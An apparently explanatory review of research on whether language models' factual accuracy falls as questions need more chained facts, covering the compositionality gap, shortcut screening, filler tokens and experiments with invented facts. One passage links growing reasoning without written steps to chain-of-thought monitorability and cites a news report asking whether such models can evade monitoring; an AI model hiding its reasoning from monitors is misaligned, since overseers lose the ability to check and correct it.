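# Does a language model's factual reliability fall as its answer needs more inferential steps?

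## What a hop is and how its cost is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It answers a question by continuing the text of the question. Often the training text did not state the answer outright, and the model has to combine several facts that the text stated separately. Researchers call this multi-hop question answering. They study it partly because a model can have every fact it needs and still get the answer wrong.

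A hop is one fact needed on the way to an answer, and a k-hop question needs k facts in sequence. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" This is a 2-hop question because answering it takes two facts: Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and he was born in 1946. Spielberg is called the bridge entity because the second fact is about him, though the question never names him. Combining the two facts is called composition.

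Some of the facts can come from the model's memory, which is what training has stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. Others can come from the context, which is what the user supplies in the prompt, such as an article about the film. The model can combine the facts through written reasoning, also called chain of thought, where it writes that Spielberg directed *Jaws* before giving the year. In latent reasoning, it writes only "1946", so any combining happens inside the network.

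A model can also answer correctly without combining facts. Film guides may print Spielberg's year of birth near the title *Jaws* so often that the title alone leads the model to 1946. Or the model may favour the 1940s because that is a plausible decade of birth for a director working in 1975. Because of such shortcuts, the hop count describes the question better than it describes how the model answers it. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3 questions of this kind (film, to director, to year of birth) and searched its layers for the director. When the model answered correctly, they found no detectable sign of the director before the year appeared.

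### The compositionality gap

In this research, a model "knows" a fact if it answers correctly when asked about that fact alone. Press and colleagues used this definition in 2023 to define the field's best-known measure, the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick restate the gap as the proportion of cases in which a model gets each single-hop question right but the combined question wrong. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) defines the corresponding success rate, the composition rate, as how often a model that answers both single-hop questions correctly also answers the two-hop question correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) call this rate "latent composability" when the model writes no intermediate step.

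Unfortunately, papers divide by different things. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, subtract one accuracy from another, while Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, start from the wrong answers and count how many had both parts right. To see how much this matters, imagine a model that faces 100 two-hop questions. It knows both facts for 60 of them and gets 45 of those 60 right. For the other 40 it lacks at least one fact, but it gets 5 right anyway. Its accuracy is 50%, and the same results yield all of these figures:

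| Measure | Calculation | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition rate | 45 / 60 | 75% | Yang and colleagues |
| Compositionality gap, as a share of questions with both facts known | 15 / 60 | 25% | Khandelwal and Pavlick |
| Gap as a difference in points | 60 − 50 | 10 points | Alazraki and colleagues |
| Share of wrong answers with both parts right | 15 / 50 | 30% | Meng and colleagues |

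The 25% is the compositionality gap, because it is calculated only from questions where the model had what it needed. In real models, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured gaps from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model they tried (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion). Their four tasks included some arithmetic and translation as well as facts.

### Missing facts and failed combining

Accuracy can fall with the number of hops for two separate reasons. A longer chain needs more facts, so the model is more likely to lack one. And even with all the facts, it has more combining to do. In symbols:

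accuracy = P(all facts known) × composition rate + lucky or shortcut answers

For the imaginary model, that is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.50. The 0.05 comes from right answers to questions where a fact was missing. Shortcuts can also produce right answers where no fact was missing, which inflates the composition rate and is harder to spot.

Final accuracy alone cannot show whether a model failed because it could not do one of the steps or because it could not combine them. Alazraki and colleagues showed this by running sixteen models, all using written reasoning, on two sets of two-step questions. Bamboogle, by Press and colleagues, requires two facts in a row. AgentCoMa requires a common-sense choice followed by one piece of arithmetic, such as picking out the groceries that keep at room temperature and then adding up the bill. Average accuracy on the full questions was almost the same, 52%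 on Bamboogle and 51% on AgentCoMa. But on Bamboogle the models got both steps right separately only 53% of the time, and over 80% of their failures involved a step they could not do. On AgentCoMa they got both steps right separately 80% of the time, and in about three-quarters of their failures they could do each step but not the two together. More knowledge would help with the Bamboogle failures but do little for most of the AgentCoMa failures.

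The luck term appears in the same data. Llama 3.3 70B answered 71.2% of the full Bamboogle questions correctly, but it answered both steps correctly for only 67.2%. So on at least 4% of the questions, it reached the right answer despite failing one or both steps when asked them separately.

A model can know both facts perfectly and still fail completely to combine them, at least in a small artificial world. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on invented symbols until it had learned the individual facts. Its two-hop answers stayed near chance whenever the second fact had never been used as the second hop of a training question.

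### What multiplication predicts

If a model makes no errors when combining facts and never gets the right answer by luck, its accuracy is the probability that it has learned all k facts. If it has learned each one with probability p, independently of the others, that probability is p^k.

| Accuracy on one fact | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

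A 15-point difference in accuracy on single facts becomes a factor of two at four hops. Accuracy would fall with more hops even for a model that combined facts perfectly, so a falling curve alone is not evidence that a model has trouble combining them.

The baseline rests on two assumptions, stated by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*: the model does as well on a part inside the chain as on that part alone, and success on one part is independent of success on another. The chain rule of probability, which Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply to question answering in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, holds without any assumptions. Under this rule, the chance of getting every step right is the chance of getting step one right, times the chance of getting step two right given that step one was right, and so on. The product simplifies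 to p^k only if every factor equals p. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a system that retrieves documents hop by hop, treats the equal-factor version as a simplifying approximation and notes that success at one hop generally depends on earlier hops.

On some tasks, errors at different steps seem roughly independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that, for some models, one type of carrying error in long addition is consistent with every carry having the same independent chance of error. But long addition repeats one operation. Chains of facts are less uniform, and their accuracy departs from p^k in at least three ways.

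Errors tend to fall on the same questions, so models answer more questions fully correctly than p^k, the rate expected if errors at each step were independent. On Bamboogle, the sixteen models averaged 69% on each step, so independence predicts that they would get both right about 48% of the time. They did so 53% of the time, and every model beat its own prediction. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model, the predicted rate was 29% and the observed rate was 42%. Fame is probably part of the explanation, since a model that can name a film's director is likely dealing with a well-known film, and well-known films tend to have well-documented directors.

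Errors can also cluster because one causes the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *The Deterministic Horizon* that a mistake at one step made a mistake at the next more likely. Their tasks required models to track a changing state, as in a permutation puzzle, so the result may not apply to chains of facts.

A model can also get a step wrong and still reach the right answer. If it believed Oliver Stone directed *Jaws*, it would still give the director's birth year correctly, because Stone and Steven Spielberg were both born in 1946. Meng and colleagues looked for such cases using two-hop questions whose facts were in two supplied documents. When the question and both documents were in English, the model had failed the first sub-question but passed the second in 7% of its correct answers. The share was 33% when the questions were in Chinese and the documents were in a mixture of languages.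 These answers were not all luck, since the first document still influenced them. Models that write out their reasoning can also go back and fix a mistake. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) raises this as one objection to a popular argument that, if each token (a word or piece of a word) has a 1% chance of error, a 100-token answer has only a 37% chance of being right.

Differences in difficulty can also push overall accuracy above or below p^k. Consider four hops with an average accuracy of 0.80. If three of them sit at 0.95 and the last at 0.35, the product is 0.30, well below the 0.41 that p^k gives. If the variation is instead between questions, with four hops at 0.95 in half of them and four at 0.65 in the other half, the average per hop is still 0.80, but overall accuracy is 0.50. Uneven chains occur in practice. On the four-hop questions in *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026),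 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 85% and 87% on each of the first three steps and 66% on the fourth, even though it received the correct earlier answers each time.

So an accuracy above p^k does not establish that a model combines facts well, and one below it does not establish the opposite.

### What an experiment has to control

Before concluding that extra hops cause extra errors, an experimenter has to account for four other things that tend to change with the hop count.

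The basic check of whether a model knows the facts in a chain is to ask about each one separately and drop the chain if the model gets any of them wrong. But one correct answer may be luck, so in *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked about each fact in several phrasings and required consistent answers. This removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that a single check had let through, and the single check had overstated the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A six-hop chain survives filtering only if the model knows all six facts, so the long chains that remain may be more often about famous subjects. Comparing models that know different amounts raises a similar problem, so Yang and colleagues compare them only on questions for which every model knows both facts.

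Some questions allow shortcuts, which let a model answer without working through every step. To exclude them, Detkov and colleagues discard a chain if Wikidata, a public database of facts, directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain. Meng and colleagues discard questions that their models can answer with one of the necessary documents missing. Yang and colleagues built a test set, SOCRATES, that screens out likely shortcuts. The composition rates they measured on it were about a third of those on a similar set without the screening.

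**Difficulty of each hop.** Questions that need the same number of facts can differ greatly in difficulty. Yu and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B questions that each drew on four dated events. Among questions where it knew every fact, it failed 38.5% of those that required stepping forward in time from one event to another, and 92.9% of those that required ranking events. The groups were small (13 and 14 questions), but hop count is unlikely to explain a 54-point difference at the same depth. With accuracy figures for each hop, one can multiply the actual values instead of assuming that every hop has the same accuracy p.

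**Number of distractors.** Distractors are pieces of irrelevant text that sit alongside the facts in the context. With too few of them, a multi-hop question can become a single-hop one because only one candidate answer fits. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that 35% of the bridge-entity questions it examined were effectively single-hop because their distractors were too weak. Adding more distractors makes every hop harder, whatever the length of the chain, so Wan and colleagues built a test set in which they could vary hops and distractors separately. Keeping the two separate is difficult. Detkov and colleagues mix sixteen decoy chains into every prompt, whatever the number of hops, but the decoys use the same relations as the real chain and so get longer with it. A two-hop prompt contains about 34 facts and a six-hop prompt about 102, so the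 model has to search through more facts as well as make more hops.

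## Chains of known facts answered without written reasoning

The most direct way to measure how combining facts affects accuracy is to test a model only on chains whose individual facts it can recall, and to have it answer without writing anything first. If accuracy still falls as the chains get longer, missing knowledge is not the reason.

### Wikidata chains of one to six hops

Detkov and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology, ran this experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. They made each chain by starting at a popular entity in Wikidata and following links at random, using only 30 relations that each have a single right answer, such as a person's father or year of birth. They threw out any chain in which one entity's name revealed a later one, as "University of Chicago" reveals Chicago. They kept 200 chains of each length from one hop to six.

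The models answered with their reasoning mode off. To test memory, the experimenters put no supporting facts in the prompt, and they used a chain only if the model had answered each of its facts correctly as a separate question. To test context, they stated the facts in the prompt but gave every entity an invented name, so the model could not rely on memory. They then repeated the context test with the real names, which let the model use both its memory and the prompt. Every prompt that stated the facts also included the sixteen decoy chains.

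Answering from memory, three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron) got between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions right, but none got more than 12% right at four or more hops. These are composition rates, so the compositionality gap was 36% to 63% at two hops and at least 88% at four or more.

Luck can't explain much of a fall this steep, though models may have passed the check on some facts without knowing them, and a six-hop chain has six facts where that could happen. Even if one pass in twenty were lucky, a model would still know all six facts in about 74% of the six-hop chains, and these models answered 2% to 6% of them correctly.

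With the facts in context, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. But their accuracy still fell on longer chains. Kimi went from 99% at three hops to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek was down to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. Guessing the end of one of the seventeen chains at random would be right about 6% of the time. Part of the decline may come from having to search through more facts, because the number in the prompt also doubles between three hops and six.

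The same models that combine two facts perfectly when both are in the prompt do so only about half the time from memory. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a related pattern with invented facts, which models could combine when both appeared in the same training document or prompt. Facts in a prompt are probably easier to combine because the model can match a name in one line to the same name in another. From memory, it has to produce the bridge entity internally and then use it to retrieve the second fact.

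The models scored highest on long chains when the prompts used real names. At six hops, the three models scored 36% to 71% with real names, 4% to 29% with invented names, and 2% to 6% from memory. Each model's score with real names exceeded the sum of its other two scores. Memory may help a model follow the text, for instance by confirming a link it would otherwise have missed among the decoys. But real names also make guessing easier. If a chain starts from a Japanese film and only a few of the seventeen possible answers relate to Japan, the model can narrow the options without following any links. Invented names prevent this, so they give the better measure of chaining.

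Detkov and colleagues also tested the models on networks that involve no real-world knowledge. The prompt contains a list of the links in a random network and a question about the points exactly k links from a starting point. Each network has 50 to 60 points with meaningless two-letter labels and about three links per point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time, and a point three links away 12% to 24% of the time. Roughly one point in seven is two links from the start and one in four is three links away, so at three links the models did no better than naming points at random. The other twelve models, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern.

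That is much worse than the perfect two-hop scores on Wikidata facts in context, but the task is also harder in ways that have little to do with hop count. A relation such as "the director of" leads to one next entity, whereas a point in a network has several neighbours. The model has to follow all of them and then exclude any point that a shorter route also reaches.

### Chains that pass through numbers

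Experimenters cannot always turn off reasoning in commercial models, so testing these models without it requires workarounds. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) measured how well such models do mathematics when they must answer immediately. Greenblatt then built a set of multi-hop questions about ordinary facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died.

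Most of the chains run through a number because numbers can link otherwise unrelated facts. A question starts from a fact with a whole-number answer, such as an age at death, an atomic number or the size of a state legislature. That number then identifies an element, the state that joined the United States in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the corresponding year of the twentieth century. A further hop may lead to the state's motto or the winner's date of birth. Few texts would mention Tesla's age at death alongside the element radon, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the pairing.

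Greenblatt also wanted each hop to require a separate step of recall. "The 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, which would turn a two-hop question into a one-hop one. The templates avoid such phrases. They also have enough possible answers that always guessing the most likely one would score under 5%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. So the questions are sound, and at least one model had practically all the facts. Without written reasoning, the scores were far lower:

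| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |

At four hops, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance.

The Gemini figures need some care because Google does not allow users to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of the model's reply, through an intermediary service called OpenRouter, and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual set-up could have lowered the scores, or inflated them if the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter failed to pass the reasoning on. Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate at a little under 10%. One reason to doubt it is that Gemini did no better than the other models at four hops, where hidden written reasoning should have helped a great deal.

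Putting the facts in context made these questions easy, as it had with the Wikidata chains. When Greenblatt supplied a table for each hop (such as a list of prize winners by year) and repeated the question and tables several times, Opus 4.5 got all the two-hop and three-hop questions right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it had done worse than Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions right. With the tables, the model can complete each hop by searching for matching text, so the comparison suggests that the difficulty lies largely in using one stored fact to retrieve another.

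### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 in the table come from prompts with a peculiar addition. After the question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300, and only then did the model answer. These numbers are filler tokens. They are the same for every question, so they cannot contain an intermediate answer, and they do not count as written reasoning. They still raised accuracy considerably:

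| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

Meaningless text can help because a model computes at every token it reads, and the computation at later tokens can use earlier results. Three hundred extra tokens give the model three hundred more positions at which to work on the question before it answers, but the number of layers at each position stays the same.

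Greenblatt's earlier mathematics tests support the idea that the extra space filler provides matters more than its content. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% with either counting or lorem ipsum placeholder text, and to 50% with rows of dots. Greenblatt found the first measurable gains in Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no clear gains on generated arithmetic problems. More filler is not always better, and a model can improve with one kind of help and get worse with another. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 53% to 68% when the question appeared ten times but dropped to 32% with filler.

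Those mathematics results did not show whether the extra space helps only with arithmetic. The fact chains involve little arithmetic beyond adding a number to 1900, so the space probably helps with looking up facts as well. This effect also means that a model has no single composition rate without written reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro at three hops, adding meaningless filler text nearly doubles the rate.

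### Facts in parallel and facts in sequence

A question can need several facts that don't form a chain. To add Rosalind Franklin's age at death to the number of crusades, a model needs two facts, but it can recall them in either order or at the same time. Greenblatt tested models on sums of this kind and found that they were better at adding N recalled numbers than at following N hops, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six numbers, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, with a typical total close to 300.

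Accuracy fell more when the models had to use the sum to find another fact. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of two-number sums right, but only 36.0% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. Opus 4.5, with each question repeated five times, went from 85.7% to 7.3%. These models can easily name an element when the question states its atomic number, but here they had to find the number first and keep it inside the network while they used it.

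The two sets of sums differed slightly because Greenblatt left atomic numbers out of the sums that led to an element. This probably made little difference, since sums with an atomic number were about as hard for Opus 4.5 as the rest. The comparison is useful because it adds one dependent step and changes little else. The number of facts that can be recalled only after another fact is known seems to matter more than the total number of facts when estimating an answer's reliability.

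### Does every extra hop cost the same?

A simple hypothesis is that each extra hop multiplies accuracy by a constant. If a model answers nearly all single-hop questions correctly, its two-hop accuracy gives the constant directly. For Gemini 3 Pro with filler this is 0.60, so the prediction is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 at three hops and 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.22 at four. The same calculation for Greenblatt's other results gives:

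| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops, predicted | 3 hops, observed | 4 hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 36% | 34% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 3% | 5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

At three hops, the hypothesis predicts Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy well, with and without filler. For Opus 4 and GPT-4, the predictions are so low that a few lucky guesses could account for the difference, so those results provide little evidence for or against the hypothesis. At four hops, the hypothesis predicts that Gemini 3 Pro would answer about a fifth of the questions correctly, but its accuracy was near chance.

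Accuracy on the Wikidata chains also falls faster than it would if each added hop reduced it by the same proportion. At that constant rate, a model that answers 64% of two-hop questions from memory should answer 26% at four hops, but none of the three models exceeded 12%. When the facts are in the prompt, the proportional loss grows with each added hop. Kimi kept 82% of its accuracy going from three hops to four, 72% from four to five, and 50% from five to six, although the longer prompts may explain some of this.

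One explanation is that a network can do only a limited number of look-ups in a row, in which case accuracy would hold up until that limit and then collapse. The other is that the longer questions were harder for reasons besides their length. Greenblatt's questions can't distinguish between the two because the templates change with the hop count. For example, a two-hop question might end with a state's motto, while a four-hop question might go from an atomic number to a state, then to its number of counties, and then to the Miss America of a particular year, which is a more obscure fact than most mottos.

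The choice of facts can matter about as much as an extra hop. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to facts that seemed more familiar, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, a gain nearly as large as its 24-point drop from two-hop to three-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because the restricted set had no questions about award winners, a topic Greenblatt suspected the model knew unusually well.

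A mix of easy and hard questions does not explain the shortfall at four hops, though, because it raises accuracy above the prediction that assumes each added hop has the same effect, just as it raises accuracy above p^k. For accuracy to fall below that prediction, the later hops must be harder, either because of the facts they use or because of their place in the chain.

The figure of 0.60 is therefore a fair summary of how one model's performance changed from two hops to three on one set of questions. Extrapolating it to longer chains would be too optimistic on both sets of results.

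### How newer models compare

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. As a test, Gao proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder version of the question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered this correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly.

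Models have clearly improved over several years, though unevenly, with Opus 4.5 scoring lower than the older Opus 4. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) compared fourteen models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of tasks without written reasoning. It rated the tasks by how long they take a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This horizon had doubled about once a year and reached two or three minutes by mid-2026.

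OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then jumped to about 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) notes that an earlier forecast had put that level at the end of the decade. Astra's advantage was especially clear on tasks that need steps in sequence, including a multi-hop lookup task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to underlying models that predict text better and to some changes in network design. The UK AI Security Institute describes the same growth in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

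A small informal test of Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better idea of how many hops a model can manage than a long time horizon or mathematics problems, which are not chains of facts. One chain in the test grows at the front while its end stays the same, which avoids the problem with changing templates. In the shortest version, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with the national capital farthest down the Danube, then the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and then Ulm with the city where Albert Einstein was born.

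| Chain starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Both models had to give the answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Astra's 62% at five steps is well beyond anything in Greenblatt's results, where even Gemini 3 Pro was near chance at four hops. Its accuracy still falls as the chain gets longer, but by very different amounts at each step. Starting the chain at Ulm instead of the Danube lowered accuracy so little that chance could account for it. Starting one step earlier, at Einstein, removed two-thirds of the remaining accuracy, even though Einstein's birthplace is probably among the best-known facts in the chain. These are repeated attempts at a single question, so the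 exact percentages would not carry over to other chains, but adding an easy fact at the start can evidently lower accuracy a lot when five more steps depend on it.

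## Experiments that rule out memorised answers

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly because it has memorised the start of the chain and the answer together. Detkov and colleagues discarded chains whose two ends Wikidata links directly, but they did not check whether ordinary text mentions the two ends together. A biography or a film guide can easily do that even when Wikidata has no direct link. So some of the 37% to 64% that their models scored at two hops may come from memorised answers.

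To rule out memorised answers, some researchers use real facts but remove every question whose answer a model could have learned without combining facts. Others invent the facts, so that no model can have read the answer anywhere. On the screened questions, the best models of 2024 combined two real facts up to 80% of the time, but similar models often could not combine invented facts at all.

### Two ways to skip the chain

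Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. The bridge entity is 1984, but a model can arrive at "United States" without it.

A model using a subject–object shortcut goes straight from the subject of the question to the answer. For example, a great deal of text mentions both Johansson, an American actor, and the United States. A model that has learned this association is more likely to answer "United States" whenever a question about her asks for a country.

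A model uses a relation–object shortcut when it guesses the answer from the wording of the question and ignores the subject. For example, the United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so it is a good guess when a question asks for the host country, whoever the question is about.

Asking the same question about Emma Stone can reveal whether a model is using either shortcut. Stone is also an American actor, but she was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games. Both shortcuts still lead to the United States, but the correct answer is South Korea.

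Researchers can screen for shortcuts by removing part of a question and checking whether the model can still answer it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans, used this check in tests of 19 models on real facts. The researchers asked each question again without its subject, then without its first relation, and excluded cases where the model still answered correctly. In the Johansson example, they would ask the model for the host country without mentioning any person, then mentioning Johansson but not her birth.

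This check doesn't rule out a model that memorised the complete two-hop fact. If a magazine printed that the Olympics were in the United States in the year Johansson was born, a model that memorised the sentence might answer the full question correctly but fail both shortened ones. An experimenter has to look at the training text to exclude this.

### Real facts that rarely meet

Companies seldom publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues used about 4.8 billion documents as a stand-in. They removed any question whose subject and answer appeared together in one of these documents, as well as questions that models could guess. They then tested 41 models on the resulting test set, SOCRATES, which has 7,232 cases.

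The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Without written reasoning, the best models had a composition rate of about 80% when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% or 6% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Since these are composition rates, ignorance of birth years or Olympic hosts does not explain the difference. The type of bridge mattered far less when the models wrote out their reasoning, so they could evidently use a year as an intermediate step once they had written it down.

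A two-hop score for a whole test therefore depends partly on the mix of questions. A model with a composition rate of 80% for countries and 5.5% for years would score about 73% on a test with nine country bridges for every year bridge. With the proportions reversed, the same model would score about 13%, even though the questions still require two hops.

It is not settled why countries are so much easier. One plausible reason is that people often write about facts that are linked through a country, such as the capital of the country where someone was born, and less often about facts linked through a year. A model would then have had more practice at looking up facts about a country that the text describes but doesn't name. Experiments on invented facts, described below, give this idea some support.

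The screening can miss some memorised answers, because a model's real training data may include pairs that the stand-in lacks. It probably also discards some questions that would have been fair tests, because two names can appear in the same document without the model learning to link them.

The figures also come from 2024 models. Newer models do much better with numbers and years. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop number chains, while GPT-4 scored under 10%. The 5% and 60% figures come from different test sets, so they are not directly comparable. But GPT-4's low score on Greenblatt's questions suggests that they are hard in much the same way as the year questions in SOCRATES.

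Greenblatt did not search any training text, and choosing unrelated facts guards against memorised answers better for some questions than for others. One two-hop example asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union. That state is West Virginia, and any encyclopaedia article on it is likely to give both its place in the order and its motto, so a model could have learned the pairing directly.

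### Invented couples

Balesni and colleagues wanted a test that a model could pass only by combining facts. They made up 693 married couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. A model needs both facts to say where Russ's spouse was born.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they continued the models' training on a small set of new text. For 450 of the couples, the training text included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps. This was meant to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243 couples, the text included only the single facts. With 30 phrasings of each item, the training text contained 68,580 questions and answers. The main test was the two-hop question about the 243 couples.

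The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning, but were at chance when they did not.

A low score can hide partial learning, since a model may assign the right answer a higher probability without producing it. So the researchers also measured the probability that Llama and Qwen gave to the right city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from another couple's answer, even though the models had both facts and 450 worked examples. Two attempts to fix the problem by intervening inside the network also failed.

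The recall check used the same questions as the training, so the models could have passed it by memorising sentences without learning usable facts. Their success with written reasoning largely rules this out, because a model that can write "Russ is married to Hay" and then give Hay's birthplace can use both facts.

Three changes to the experiment brought latent composition above chance:

| How the model got the facts | Two-hop accuracy without written reasoning |
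|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second real | About 20% |

The model may have succeeded with shared documents by using the shortcut that SOCRATES removes. If Russ and Showing always appear in the same document, it can learn to go directly from one to the other. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Llama's accuracy also depended on what came between the two facts. It held up with a few extra details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, but fell with facts about three other couples and returned to chance with ten. Even then, the model had still learned something from the documents, because it gave the right city slightly more probability than a random one.

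In the prompt, the two facts sat among those of ten other couples in random order, and Llama had no special training.

The test with one real fact is the most informative. The researchers taught Llama facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Then they asked who created her favourite language. Because she is invented, no text could have paired her with Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. They did this with 17 sets of facts, each linking invented people to a different kind of real thing.

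Llama correctly recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If nearly all of those correct answers came from questions where it could recall the real fact, its composition rate was roughly 0.20 / 0.65, or 31%. Its results varied widely with the type of entity, as they do in SOCRATES. Still, the experiment shows that language models can combine two facts they learned separately without writing out intermediate steps.

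It also makes the result for the invented couples harder to interpret. The same 8-billion-parameter model combined facts in one experiment and showed no sign of doing so in the other. The researchers found that learning rate, length of training and the number of phrasings did not explain the difference. They describe the result as surprising and do not claim to explain it.

### A hundred thousand invented people

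Fine-tuning is a poor imitation of how a model learns most of its facts, because it adds only a little text after the model has been trained on billions of pages. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Yannis Karmim and colleagues, avoids this problem by training models from scratch on text in which every person is invented.

The dataset describes 100,000 people. Each has six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question asks for the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers split the people into two halves of 50,000, keeping each person in the same half as their friend and enemy. They trained every model on short biographies of all 100,000 people. In nine versions of the experiment, they added extra text about people in the first half, usually text that combined two facts. They then trained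 each model further on questions about three-quarters of the people in the first half, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the whole second half.

With biographies alone, the model answered 97% of one-hop questions about the second half and about 1% of two-hop questions. The extra text changed the results for the first half only:

| Extra text about the first half | Example | Two-hop accuracy, first half | Two-hop accuracy, second half |
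|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1% | 1% |
| Names the friend | "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
| Leaves out the friend's name | "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
| Both, as sentences and as database-style entries | | 76% | 1% |

Every version left the second half at 1% or 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its original training presented that person in combinations. Their result held for both a Llama-style network and the older GPT-2 design.

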